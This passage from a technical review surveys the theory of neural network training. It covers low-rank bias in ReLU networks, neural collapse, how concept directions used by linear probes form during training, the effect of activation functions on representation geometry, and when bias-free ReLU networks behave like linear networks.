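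In the experiment, the inputs were just over 90 degrees apart, where the theory predicts the highest stable rank. Of 288 runs, 79 reached a negligible loss, and all of these had rank two. The theorem does not cover the other 209 runs.

Timor and colleagues say their result covers "most" datasets of two examples. That is generous, because the result requires the two inputs to be more than 90 degrees apart, and random directions in the plane meet that condition only half the time. A linear network trained on the same data would also end at rank two, because a single hidden direction can't produce two independent outputs. With a ReLU, a rank-one solution does exist, but training doesn't reach it.

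### Deeper ReLU networks

With enough layers, the penalty on squared weights does favour low rank in ReLU networks. Timor and colleagues considered a network with one output and positive targets, and supposed that some network with k weight matrices, each of size at most B, fits the data. (The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) In the smallest-weight solution with k′ matrices, the ratio of the largest singular value to the size, averaged over all the matrices, is at least

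(1/B)^(k/k′)

A matrix with a ratio of 1 has rank exactly one. If three matrices of size 4 can fit the data, the guaranteed ratio is 0.25 for a network of three matrices, 0.87 for 30 and 0.99 for 300. The proof adds layers with a single unit, which only pass the output along. Classifiers can have negative outputs, so they need two units in each added layer, and the guaranteed ratio approaches 0.71 instead of 1 as layers are added.

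The theorem applies to the solution with the smallest weights. Nobody has shown that gradient flow on squared error without weight decay tends towards that solution in ReLU networks. The theorem also bounds only an average, so it doesn't identify which layers have low rank.

Small starting weights can be studied separately by looking at how a network leaves the saddle point at zero. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, the network is nearly linear at this stage, and earlier work found that every layer has rank one during this first escape, as in a linear network.

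The timing of learning in linear networks also carries over to nonlinear ones. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies networks with smooth activation functions in which r layers start with weights of size ε. The time to escape the saddle grows with log(1/ε) when r = 2 and as ε^(−(r−2)) when r is 3 or more. Deep linear networks whose layers all start small follow the same laws, with r equal to the total number of layers. With four small layers, starting with weights ten times smaller makes the escape take about a hundred times longer.

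Their theory requires some correlation between the target and the inputs, so it doesn't cover parity tasks. They also found that a network with one output leaves the saddle only once, with all the features of the target growing together. A linear network with one output also leaves the saddle only once, because it has only one mode.

ReLU networks don't become linear as their weights shrink, and they first escape the saddle at zero differently from linear networks. Bantzis and colleagues proved that, in the fastest escape direction, the second singular value of layer ℓ is smaller than the first by a factor of at least about ℓ^(1/4), up to a constant that depends on the data. Later layers are therefore closer to rank one, but the guarantee improves slowly, since a layer must be 16 times as deep to halve the bound. The ReLUs also have almost no effect in the later layers, because nearly all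 the values they receive are positive or close to zero.

The early layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight evenly spaced points on a circle, whose targets alternate between 1 and −1, and a network with three weight matrices. If every matrix has rank one, the network acts like a single ReLU unit, and its best escape speed is 0.414. A network with a rank-two first layer can compute

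max(|x₁| − |x₂|, 0)

up to scale, and this gives an escape speed of 0.5. In simulations, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

In this example, the linear theory fails to predict the rank, and it also fails to predict any learning, because the inputs and targets are uncorrelated and a linear network would learn nothing from them.

Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits, starting from small weights. After the first plateau, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six. A second large singular value appeared towards the end of training. This resembles the pattern in linear networks, where rank rises from saddle to saddle. But it is a single experiment on an easy dataset, and their theorem covers only the escape from the first saddle. The theorem also concerns the fastest escape direction,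 which is computationally hard to find in the worst case, even for a network with one hidden layer.

So a bias towards low rank carries over to deep ReLU networks, but the linear result that all layers share the same rank does not.

The linear proof is hard to extend to ReLU networks because it uses the whole conserved matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. In those networks, gradient flow generally conserves only the diagonal entries, each of which is the squared norm of a unit's outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights. Le and Jegelka (2022) show in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon* that the off-diagonal entry for two units is also conserved if both units are active for the same examples throughout training. They use such conserved quantities to prove a low-rank result for linear layers at the end of a ReLU classifier, but not for the ReLU layers before them.

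### Bottleneck rank

Bantzis and colleagues propose that ReLU networks keep a different kind of rank low. The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest k for which f can be split into two steps, f(x) = h(g(x)), where g(x) has only k components. (Both steps have to be piecewise linear, as the functions of ReLU networks are.)

For instance, let m = max(|x₁| − |x₂|, 0) and let the outputs be m, 2m and max(m − 1, 0). The bottleneck rank is one, because all three outputs can be computed from m. Computing m requires both inputs, so the first weight matrix still needs rank two. For a linear function, the bottleneck rank equals the ordinary rank.

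This definition allows high-rank layers near the input. Earlier work on very deep ReLU networks with weight decay found a similar structure, in which most of the middle layers had the same low rank and a few layers at either end had higher ranks. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training from small weights raises the bottleneck rank step by step, as training a linear network raises the ordinary rank. To prove this, they would have to show that nearly rank-one layers stay that way until the next saddle.

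Any function with a single output has a bottleneck rank of at most one, so the conjecture is not very informative about networks that have one output. Smaller starting weights are enough to make a linear network's plateaus more distinct, but the six-layer experiment suggests that ReLU networks may also need more layers.

### Neural collapse and its linear model

Classifiers provide another test of the low-rank bias. If training continues after a network has classified every training example correctly, its last hidden layer often develops a pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020. The hidden representations of each class gather at one point. These points are equally far from their common average and, measured from that average, as widely separated in angle as possible. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes any two are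 about 96 degrees apart. The readout weights for each class also line up with the direction from the average to that class's point.

Most theories of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model. It replaces everything before the last few layers with a freely adjustable vector for each training example, and trains these vectors together with the remaining weights. This assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to map each training example to any vector.

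If the remaining layers have no activation functions, this model is a deep linear network with one-hot inputs, like the network that learned about the canary, salmon, oak and rose. The weights from each example's input unit are that example's free vector. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) states this equivalence.

Because the free vectors leave out the content of the images, the model can't show which classes are easy to confuse or how a network treats new images. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, tested whether a real network could supply the free vectors. They trained a small unconstrained model until it collapsed, attached its final layers to an untrained 20-layer convolutional network, and trained only the convolutional part on CIFAR-10, after which the collapse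 returned. This shows that the network can place its training images almost freely, but not that ordinary training would place them the same way.

Neural collapse can also occur in earlier layers, where researchers call it deep neural collapse. The 2023 paper proved that, with two classes, squared error and weight decay, deep collapse is the best solution for any number of ReLU layers, unless the weight decay is so strong that the best weights are all zero.

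### When fewer directions are better

Collapse can stop being optimal when there are more classes, because it gives every class its own direction, and weight decay in a deep network heavily penalizes each direction. *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) proves that deep collapse is not optimal for ReLU networks with at least ten classes and three layers after the free vectors, or at least six classes and four layers. Its numerical results suggest that three classes are enough with four layers. Collapse is still optimal with only two classes or two layers.

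The networks have no biases, so collapse means that K classes have K perpendicular representations. The better solution uses fewer directions than collapse does. With ten classes, it uses five features, A to E, and represents each class by a different pair, such as A and B. The hidden layers then need rank five instead of ten.

The readout still has to give ten independent outputs, and the last ReLU makes this possible. The final hidden layer has one unit for each pair of features, with weights of −1 for the two features in that pair and 1 for the other three. The unit for CD receives 2 from class AB, 0 from class AC and −2 from class CD. After the ReLU, it responds only to the three classes that share no feature with CD. The ten-by-ten matrix of unit values for each class has rank five before the ReLU and rank ten after it.

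Earlier work had proved that deep collapse is optimal in a linear model with the same squared-error loss, but this does not hold for the ReLU network. The penalty favours low rank in both models. Without a ReLU, however, rank-five hidden layers can't produce ten independent outputs, so only the ReLU network can reduce the rank and still fit the targets.

A linear network can also do this with cross-entropy loss, because the correct class only needs the highest score. Garrod and Keating (2024) proved in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* that collapse is not optimal in the linear model with weight decay when there are at least six classes and two layers after the free vectors, or at least four classes and three layers.

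The weight-decay formula shows why. Suppose there are ten classes with one example each, and the correct score must beat every other score by at least 1. Consider three ways to arrange the classes:

- **Collapse** uses nine directions, with all the classes equally far apart.
- **Pairs** uses five directions. Each class is opposite one partner and perpendicular to the other eight classes.
- **Circle** uses two directions, with the classes evenly spaced around a circle.

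The table gives the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by the number of matrices. The free vectors count as one matrix.

| Matrices | Collapse | Pairs | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

Collapse is the cheapest of the three with two matrices, pairs with three or four, and the circle with six or more.

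Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis showed that the bias towards low rank doesn't require weight decay. Once a network trained with cross-entropy loss classifies every example correctly, its weights can keep growing forever, because scaling them up always lowers the loss. Their direction then tends towards a critical point of the problem in the table, which is to minimise the sum of squared weights while keeping the correct class's score at least 1 above every other score. Garrod and colleagues also proved that, among solutions with certain symmetries, the circle is the best arrangement in the limit of infinite depth. In their simulations of the linear model with ten classes, the final rank fell as they added layers.

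The circle uses fewer directions than collapse and reaches a lower training loss, but that doesn't make it a better classifier. The loss is lower because the circle's scores can grow larger for the same total weight, which makes the outputs more confident. Neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart on the circle, compared with 96 degrees under collapse. Garrod and colleagues suggest that such solutions may generalise worse.

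### Why networks still collapse

If low-rank solutions are better in deep models, we need to explain why real networks so often collapse. One reason Garrod and Keating give is that, when weight decay is weak, the linear model has collapsed solutions where the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature, so training can easily stop there.

The other reason is width. Many weight settings give the same scores, and Garrod and Keating counted the dimensions of the set of weights that produces each solution. In narrow networks, this set has fewer dimensions for collapse than for a solution of lower rank r. As the width grows, the ratio of the collapse set's dimension to the lower-rank set's rises towards (K − 1)/r, which is 1.8 for ten classes and r = 5. Collapse also became more frequent in their simulations as they widened the network or weakened the weight decay. They present the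 counting argument as a heuristic, since a larger set of solutions isn't necessarily easier to reach.

The 2026 work on training without weight decay adds an explanation based on the starting weights. Larger singular values grow faster, which pushes a deep linear network towards low rank early in training. But if the network starts with random weights and is wide enough, the randomness averages out and early training moves towards collapse instead.

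ReLU networks show the same competing effects. In the ReLU version of the unconstrained model, Súkeník and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the rank, while greater width made collapse more likely, even though collapse had a higher loss. They then trained a 20-layer convolutional network followed by five fully connected layers, with ordinary weight decay on all the weights. In the third fully connected layer, the class means had rank eight or nine on CIFAR-10 and between five and seven on handwritten digits. Full collapse would have given rank ten in both cases.

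These experiments used large weight decay (0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for the digits), and on CIFAR-10 the rank fell below ten only when weight decay was high. They show that the low-rank preference can affect a real network, but not that it usually determines the final representation.

Garrod and Keating also proved that collapse is not optimal in the ReLU model with cross-entropy loss, assuming at least ten classes, at least five layers and a technical condition on the class means. The linear model with cross-entropy loss therefore correctly predicted that lower-rank solutions can beat collapse, though ReLU networks can reach low rank through different arrangements, such as the shared features above.

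In all of these studies, the examples of each class still gather at one point, and only the arrangement of the points changes. In *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) proved that this gathering itself limits the rank of the weights in general nonlinear networks with weight decay. At a critical point, the gradient of the weight-decay term cancels the gradient of the unpenalised loss, so each weight matrix is a multiple of the latter gradient. Each distinct example contributes at most one direction to that gradient. Therefore, if a layer maps all its examples to K points, with one label per point, every later weight matrix has rank at most K.

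When the classes have only partly collapsed, their bound on a matrix's distance from rank K is proportional to the remaining variation within classes divided by the strength of the weight decay. With very weak weight decay, the bound is too loose to be very informative unless the collapse is almost complete.

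## How concept directions form during training

When the examples of each class gather at one point, the arrangement of the points determines whether a concept shared by several classes has a consistent direction. Suppose the four classes are red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. In the network's hidden layer, the step from the red circles to the red squares gives one direction for "square", and the step from the blue circles to the blue squares gives another. The concept has a single direction if the two steps are parallel. In full neural collapse, all four points are equally far apart, so the two steps are perpendicular.

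Many tools for inspecting and controlling neural networks rely on a concept having a similar direction in different contexts. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden representations. A probe trained to recognise squares among red objects works on blue objects only if "square" has a similar direction for both colours. Steering, which adds a concept's direction to a hidden representation to change the output, relies on the same assumption.

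According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Elhage and colleagues popularised the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 for the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. People now use the term for several claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that these claims form a family and differ in which representations they treat as the same. For probes and steering, the important claim is that a concept keeps its direction when other properties of the input change.

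A good deal of evidence suggests that language models have concept directions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes directions for places and dates, and one that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. It also describes an argument that next-word prediction and the implicit bias of gradient descent together produce such directions. But such arguments describe only the end of training, and some predict perfectly parallel directions, which real networks seldom have. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) used a linear network to work out how the directions change during training.

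### Measuring alignment

Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. We can write the average hidden representation of each of the four classes as

h(s, c) = h₀ + s·h_S + c·h_C + sc·h_SC

The shape direction is then 2(h_S + h_SC) for red objects and 2(h_S − h_SC) for blue ones. The interaction vector h_SC is the part of the shape direction that depends on colour. The alignment score α is the cosine between the two directions. If h_S and h_SC are perpendicular,

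α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖h_SC‖²/‖h_S‖²

For example, if h_S = (1, 0) and h_SC = (0, 0.5), the two directions are (2, 1) and (2, −1), so ν is 0.25 and α is 0.6. Yang and colleagues treat h_S as signal and h_SC as noise, so ν is a noise-to-signal ratio. This "noise" is a systematic effect of colour, not random variation.

The inputs and the targets each have their own ratio. If the network has one output for shape and another for colour, the targets have no interaction, so their ratio is 0. If it has a separate output for each of the four classes, the targets' ratio is 1.

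Alignment affects how well a shape probe taken from red objects classifies blue ones. Suppose the blue squares and blue circles are four standard deviations apart, and we take the shape direction from red objects but set the threshold midway between the two blue classes. If the probe's scores are roughly Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, it misclassifies 2.3% of blue objects when α = 1, 9.1% when α = 0.67 and half of them when α = 0.

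### Solving the linear network

The solution needs two assumptions. The first is that the data are symmetric, meaning that the four classes are equally common and that swapping squares with circles, or red with blue, leaves all similarities between examples unchanged. The shape and interaction patterns are then separate modes, which do not affect each other during training.

The second assumption is that the readout weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer, given a penalty on their squared size. This approximates a network whose readout learns much faster than its input weights.

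Let x, y and λ be the strengths of a mode in the similarity matrices of the inputs, the targets and the hidden layer. If γ is the inverse of the penalty's strength, each mode obeys

dλ/dt = 2γxyλ/(1 + γλ)²

λ grows exponentially at a rate of 2γxy while it is small. Once λ is large, the denominator is close to γ²λ², and λ grows only as 2√(xyt/γ). λ never stops growing, because larger hidden activities allow smaller readout weights, which lowers the penalty.

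The ratio of the interaction mode to the shape mode therefore approaches

r = √(νₓν_y)

where νₓ and ν_y are the ratios for the inputs and the targets. The final alignment is

α = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

With an input ratio of 1 and a target ratio of 0.04, r is 0.2 and the final alignment is 0.67. The alignment is 0 for the inputs alone and 0.92 for the targets. If either ratio is zero, the final alignment is 1. A network with separate outputs for shape and colour should therefore end with parallel directions even if the input directions are far from parallel.

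The starting weights don't affect this endpoint, provided both modes start above zero. Without the penalty, large random initial weights could preserve much of the original hidden geometry, as in the lazy regime. The endpoint also doesn't require an optimal readout. In the minimum weight-norm solution, which ordinary training from very small weights approaches, a mode has strength √(xy) in the hidden similarities, which gives the same r.

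### More hidden layers

For deeper networks, Yang and colleagues assume that every hidden layer contributes equally to each mode. Each layer then multiplies the noise-to-signal ratio by the same factor. After training a network with L hidden layers, the ratio in layer ℓ is

νₓ^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) · ν_y^(ℓ/(L+1))

In the example with ratios of 1 and 0.04, a network with three hidden layers has these final alignments:

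| | Noise-to-signal ratio | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | 0 |
| First hidden layer | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Third hidden layer | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Targets | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The last hidden layer reaches an alignment of 0.84, compared with 0.67 in a network with only one hidden layer. Adding layers brings the last one closer to the targets, so depth improves its alignment only if the targets are better aligned than the inputs, and worsens it if the inputs are better aligned.

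### Why alignment can rise and then fall

When νₓν_y is less than 1 and the initial alignment is below its final value, alignment overshoots that value before returning to it. The shape mode grows faster at first, which pushes α towards 1. It then slows as γλ becomes large, while the interaction mode, still growing exponentially, starts to catch up.

The next table continues the example with one hidden layer. Both modes start equally strong, γ is 1, and xy is 1 for the shape mode and 0.04 for the interaction mode.

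| Starting strength of each mode | Highest alignment | Time with alignment of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | from 1.8 to 79 |
| 0.0001 | above 0.999 | from 1.5 to 156 |

Making the starting weights ten times smaller lowers the starting strengths a hundredfold, because strengths depend on squared weights. The interaction mode then has further to grow before it becomes noticeable, so the period of high alignment lasts longer. Yang and colleagues proved that the length of this period grows in proportion to the logarithm of one over the starting strength. If training stops at any fixed time, small enough starting weights will therefore make alignment look permanently near-perfect, even though it would eventually fall to 0.67 with more training.

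As in category learning, the network learns the strong mode (shape in general) before the weak one (how the targets for shape depend on colour). The earlier solution for category learning, in which both layers learn at the same speed, also produces the overshoot. If the modes have singular values of 1 and 0.2 and both start at 0.001, alignment peaks at 0.99 and then falls to 0.67.

That agreement is reassuring because the optimal-readout assumption is least accurate early in training. Yang and colleagues compared it with ordinary gradient descent in a linear network with four hidden units, whose readout started at zero. Over 12 random seeds, the two versions differed at first, with an early peak in alignment when the readout was always optimal, but became similar once the ordinary readout was close to optimal. The exact early curve therefore does not reliably predict ordinary training, and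 the size of any peak will depend on how the two layers are initialized.

### Tests in residual networks

To test these predictions, Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional residual networks on 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. They used red and blue cubes and spheres, and let the object's size, the viewing angle and the colours of the walls and floor vary. The targets included a shape–colour interaction whose strength they could set. They ran each condition with 20 random seeds.

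- **Initial scale:** in networks with two residual blocks, larger starting weights led to a lower maximum alignment. The variance of the starting weights ranged over a factor of 1,000.
- **Depth:** networks with two, four, six and eight blocks had increasing alignment in their last layer at the end of training.
- **Layer:** in the networks with eight blocks, later layers had higher alignment than earlier ones.

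All three results go in the direction the linear theory predicts. The first two are more convincing because the experiments changed the supposed cause and the outcome changed as predicted. However, adding a residual block also adds weights and ReLUs, so the depth result may have other causes. The rise from layer to layer is the weakest evidence, because any account in which later layers come to resemble the targets would predict it. None of these experiments tested whether the linear formulas give the right values.

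A separate convolutional network, without residual connections, showed the non-monotonic pattern. Its alignment rose and fell during training, then levelled off well below 1. The targets in that experiment had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.125, so the linear theory would lead us to expect imperfect alignment.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the effect of depth in recordings from macaque visual cortex. They compared area V4 with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later in the visual pathway, using images of boats, tables, fruits and animals. These categories differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs or legs. With equal numbers of recording sites, alignment was higher in IT by about 0.68 for both concepts. Probes for limbs reached 60% accuracy on the other pair of categories in IT but 37% in V4, which is worse than guessing. This fits the prediction, but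 the two areas differ in many ways besides depth, and the recordings don't show how either representation developed.

### What an activation function does to a direction

The linear theory has only one hidden representation per layer, but in a nonlinear network we can measure alignment in either the hidden units' weighted sums of inputs or their outputs.

If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is s + c, the sum is 2 for red squares, 0 for red circles and blue squares, and −2 for blue circles. Changing the shape changes this sum by 2 for either colour. After the ReLU, the unit's activity is 2 for red squares and 0 for everything else, so shape affects the activity only for red objects.

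Yang and colleagues proved that erf and leaky ReLU activation functions never improve positive alignment in an infinitely wide layer with symmetric data and Gaussian weighted sums. Erf is an S-shaped function much like tanh, and leaky ReLU shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. If shape and colour are equally strong, with no interaction and no variation within classes, a ReLU reduces the alignment from 1 to 0.47.

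This result concerns a single pass through a layer. Activation functions also alter training itself, and here erf and ReLU behave differently.

With erf, the final alignment of the weighted sums approaches the linear law when the units operate near the middle of the S-shaped curve and the readout penalty is weak. This is expected, because erf is almost a straight line there. Numerical solutions with a steeper erf are more informative because they still looked much like the linear law across a range of input and target ratios.

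The linear law can be badly wrong for ReLU networks. The following values come from Yang and colleagues' equations for a very wide network with one hidden layer, with shape and colour equally strong and the overall averages removed.

| Input ratio | Target ratio | Linear network | ReLU network, weighted sums | ReLU network, activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
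| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.45 |

In the first three rows, the targets have no interaction, so a linear network always reaches perfect alignment. A ReLU network does so only in its weighted sums, and only if the input ratio is at most 1. As the input ratio grows without limit, the alignment approaches −1, so the shape direction for red objects becomes nearly the reverse of the one for blue objects.

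The last row shows the opposite error. Adding a little interaction to the targets lowers alignment to 0.67 in the linear network but only to 0.94 in the ReLU network's weighted sums. ReLU networks are therefore more sensitive than linear ones to the geometry of the inputs and less sensitive to that of the targets. Yang and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this may help explain why ReLU-like functions work well for next-word prediction, where researchers can't design clean targets.

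### Experiments with tanh and ReLU

Earlier experiments had found this difference. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained 20 networks per condition, each with one hidden layer, to sort four randomly placed clusters of inputs into two classes of two clusters each.

Both kinds of network learned the task, but tanh networks came to represent mainly the two classes, with high alignment, while ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the four clusters. Over training, it became easier for a linear classifier to group the clusters in ways the network had not been trained on when it used the hidden layers of ReLU networks, and harder when it used those of tanh networks. A hidden layer with high alignment may therefore be less useful for another task, because it keeps little besides the trained labels.

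The cause is visible in the training of a single hidden unit. Let w be its input weights and f its activation function, and let εᵢ be the output error on cluster i multiplied by the unit's readout weight. Each step changes the weights in proportion to

Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ

where f′ is the slope of f. In a linear unit, f′ is always 1. If the errors are equally large, the weights then move only along x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, the direction that separates the classes.

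Suppose instead that a unit's weighted sum is 1 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂, two clusters of the same class. With a ReLU, the slopes are 1 and 0, so the next step moves the weights towards x₁ and x₂ has no effect, which makes the unit more specialised. With tanh, the slopes are 0.42 and 0.79, so the step moves the weights more towards x₂ than towards x₁, which reduces the difference between the unit's responses to the two clusters.

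Alleman and colleagues found the same contrast in random tasks with up to 32 clusters, in networks with five or ten hidden layers, and in convolutional networks trained on the photo datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10. For the photographs, they merged ten classes into five labels to measure how the original classes were arranged within each label. The effect varied in size but was always in the same direction. In simpler tasks, adding a lot of noise to the training inputs made tanh networks preserve the input geometry too, so the activation function does not by itself determine whether a network preserves that geometry.

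Unlike ReLU, tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off on both sides, and either difference might matter. Alleman and colleagues modified the ReLU to test each property separately. When they capped it at 1, so that it levelled off on both sides but kept its kink at zero, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. When they shifted the kink so that the function was linear around zero, the hidden layers moved only modestly towards the targets.

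Tanh networks resemble linear networks in how strongly their hidden layers reflect the targets, but the experiment suggests that this is mainly because tanh units level off, which linear units never do. The linear law may therefore describe the outcome in tanh networks without identifying its cause.

### Tests in DINOv3 and Gemma 4

If activation functions weaken alignment, removing one from a trained network might restore some of it. Yang and colleagues tried this in two pretrained transformers, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 E2B. They replaced the activation function in one block's feed-forward layer with a linear function, without retraining the model. They then measured alignment just after that block in the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output.

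In tests with the red and blue cubes and spheres, altering any one of DINOv3's 24 blocks raised the alignment for shape or left it unchanged.

The Gemma 4 measurements used 18 bilingual concepts, such as the change from an English word to its Spanish translation. This extends the usual evidence, which *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) describes as coming mainly from single languages. Each concept had 80 word pairs. The alignment score was the cosine similarity between the difference vectors of two word pairs, averaged over every two pairs and measured after the final block.

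| | Original model | Final block's activation function removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alignment over 18 concepts | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Average probe accuracy | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Alignment rose for all 18 concepts. The researchers trained a probe on half of each concept's word pairs to tell the two languages apart, then tested it on the other half. Its accuracy improved or stayed the same for 17 concepts and fell from 85.0% to 83.8% for French–Spanish.

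The differences in accuracy are tiny. Each test had 40 word pairs, or 80 words, so one word changes accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. The drop for French–Spanish is a single word, and the average gain is less than one word per concept. The 18 results aren't independent, because 15 of the concepts involve English and all 18 used the same split into training and test pairs. The consistent rise in alignment is stronger evidence than the change in accuracy, but it also comes from one model and one set of common words.

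The intervention also differs from the situation in the theorem because the proof doesn't cover GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU that Gemma 4 and DINOv3 use. Making GELU linear also changes the size and content of what the block adds to the residual stream, and either change could affect alignment. A useful control would disturb the block's output by a similar amount while keeping its activation function.

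The results make it plausible that activation functions slightly weaken concept directions in large models, and they suggest an easy adjustment to try when a probe transfers poorly. They do not show that the altered model is better at anything else or that steering would improve. The experiment also did not test the linear account of how directions form, because both models were already trained when it began.

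The original Gemma 4 results also show that a probe can be useful even when the word pairs' difference vectors are far from parallel. Their average cosine was only 0.207, yet the probes classified about 94% of unseen words correctly. Much of each difference vector is specific to its two words, and a probe trained on 40 pairs can average most of that out.

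## XOR, gating and ReLU networks that behave like linear ones

Without activation functions, a network cannot solve some very small problems. The best-known one is exclusive-or (XOR), where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. If we write 1 for "on" and "yes" and −1 for "off" and "no", there are four examples:

| Input | Target | Target × input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) |
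| (1, −1) | 1 | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, 1) |

The last column adds up to (0, 0), so the input-output correlation Σyx is zero and a linear network has no mode to learn. Training can only shrink the output that the random starting weights produce. The best linear prediction is 0 for every example, with a loss of 1/2.

Adding a constant to the output doesn't let a linear network compute XOR. For any linear function plus a constant, the outputs for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same sum as the outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because the inputs in each pair sum to zero. For XOR, one sum must be negative and the other positive.

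Four ReLU units are enough to solve it:

ŷ = ½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)]

Each unit is on for exactly one example, and it is linear while it is on. So linear theory might still describe a ReLU network if we know which units are on for which inputs. In some cases, the switching does not matter.

### ReLU networks that stay linear

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, studied ReLU networks without bias terms, a common simplification in theoretical work. Their argument starts by splitting the activation function into two parts:

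ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

A two-layer network without biases therefore computes

f(x) = ½W₂W₁x + ½Σₕ aₕ|wₕ·x|

where wₕ holds the input weights of hidden unit h and aₕ is its readout weight. The first term is linear, so it changes sign when x does. The second is even, which means it is the same for x and −x. If f is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x) for every x, the even term must be zero and only the linear term remains. These networks can therefore compute no odd function except a linear one, however wide they are. They can compute XOR because its target is even.

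A third layer of weights removes this restriction. For example, the function

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂))

is odd, but it isn't linear. It equals 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at both (1, 2) and (3, 3), whereas the first two values of a linear function would add up to the third.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network can follow the same path as a linear network throughout training. The data must be symmetric, meaning that for every input x with target y, the dataset also contains −x with target −y. Zero-mean Gaussian inputs with a linear target satisfy this condition in the limit of infinite data.

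Suppose the network currently computes a linear function. Its error, y − f(x), then changes sign when x does, so the error multiplied by x is the same for both members of a pair. This product determines how a hidden unit's input weights change. A ReLU unit is on for only one member of each pair, so it receives exactly half the update that a linear unit would. The same is true of the readout weights, which gives

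dW₁/dt = ½W₂ᵀ(Σyx − ½W₂W₁Σxx)

dW₂/dt = ½(Σyx − ½W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ

Substituting W₁ = √2V₁ and W₂ = √2V₂ removes the ½ inside the brackets, and V₁ and V₂ then follow the linear network's equations at half speed. The ReLU network therefore passes through the same functions as the linear network, but it takes twice as long and its weights are √2 times as large.

A network with two ReLU units is trained on two examples, x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target −1. The first unit's input and readout weights are both a, and the second unit's are both −a. The first unit responds only to the positive input and the second only to the negative one, so the output is a²x. If a² starts at 0.01, the output reaches half the target at time 4.60. A linear network with the same starting function reaches it at 2.30.

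The derivation also requires the network to start and remain linear. Zhang and colleagues assume that all the units' input weight vectors lie along one line, and that each vector's length equals the magnitude of the unit's readout weight. They also assume that the positive and negative readout weights have equal sums of squares. The absolute-value terms then cancel, and they keep cancelling during training because it multiplies all the readout weights by the same factor. If the network is wide, small random weights soon come close to meeting these assumptions. In a simulation that started from small random weights, the final theory was accurate to within 0.3%.

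The theorem also covers the logistic loss used in classification, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to training with weight decay. For whitened inputs, the theorem turns the exact solution by Braun, Dominé and colleagues into one for a ReLU network in the rich regime.

### Crediting the right cause

When the data are symmetric but the target isn't linear, the network learns the best linear fit and never improves on it. Data augmentation can cause this by accident. Lyu and colleagues analysed a procedure that adds −x with the opposite label for every training input x. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can make a network fail at a nonlinear task that it might have learned from the original data.

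They also warn that some results about ReLU networks are really results about linear ones. Lyu and colleagues proved that leaky ReLU networks trained on augmented, linearly separable data converge to the linear classifier with the widest margin between the classes. Given the equivalence, this follows from an earlier theorem about linear networks. The equivalence also explains why ReLU networks learned linear targets from Gaussian inputs about half as fast as linear networks did.

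Some proofs about such data are still needed, because the linear equations describe the path once the units have lined up, and proving that they do line up is a separate problem. The analysis in *When Both Layers Learn* starts from random weights rather than the specially arranged ones in the equivalence theorem. It notes that many earlier papers avoided this problem by preprocessing the data or altering the early part of training.

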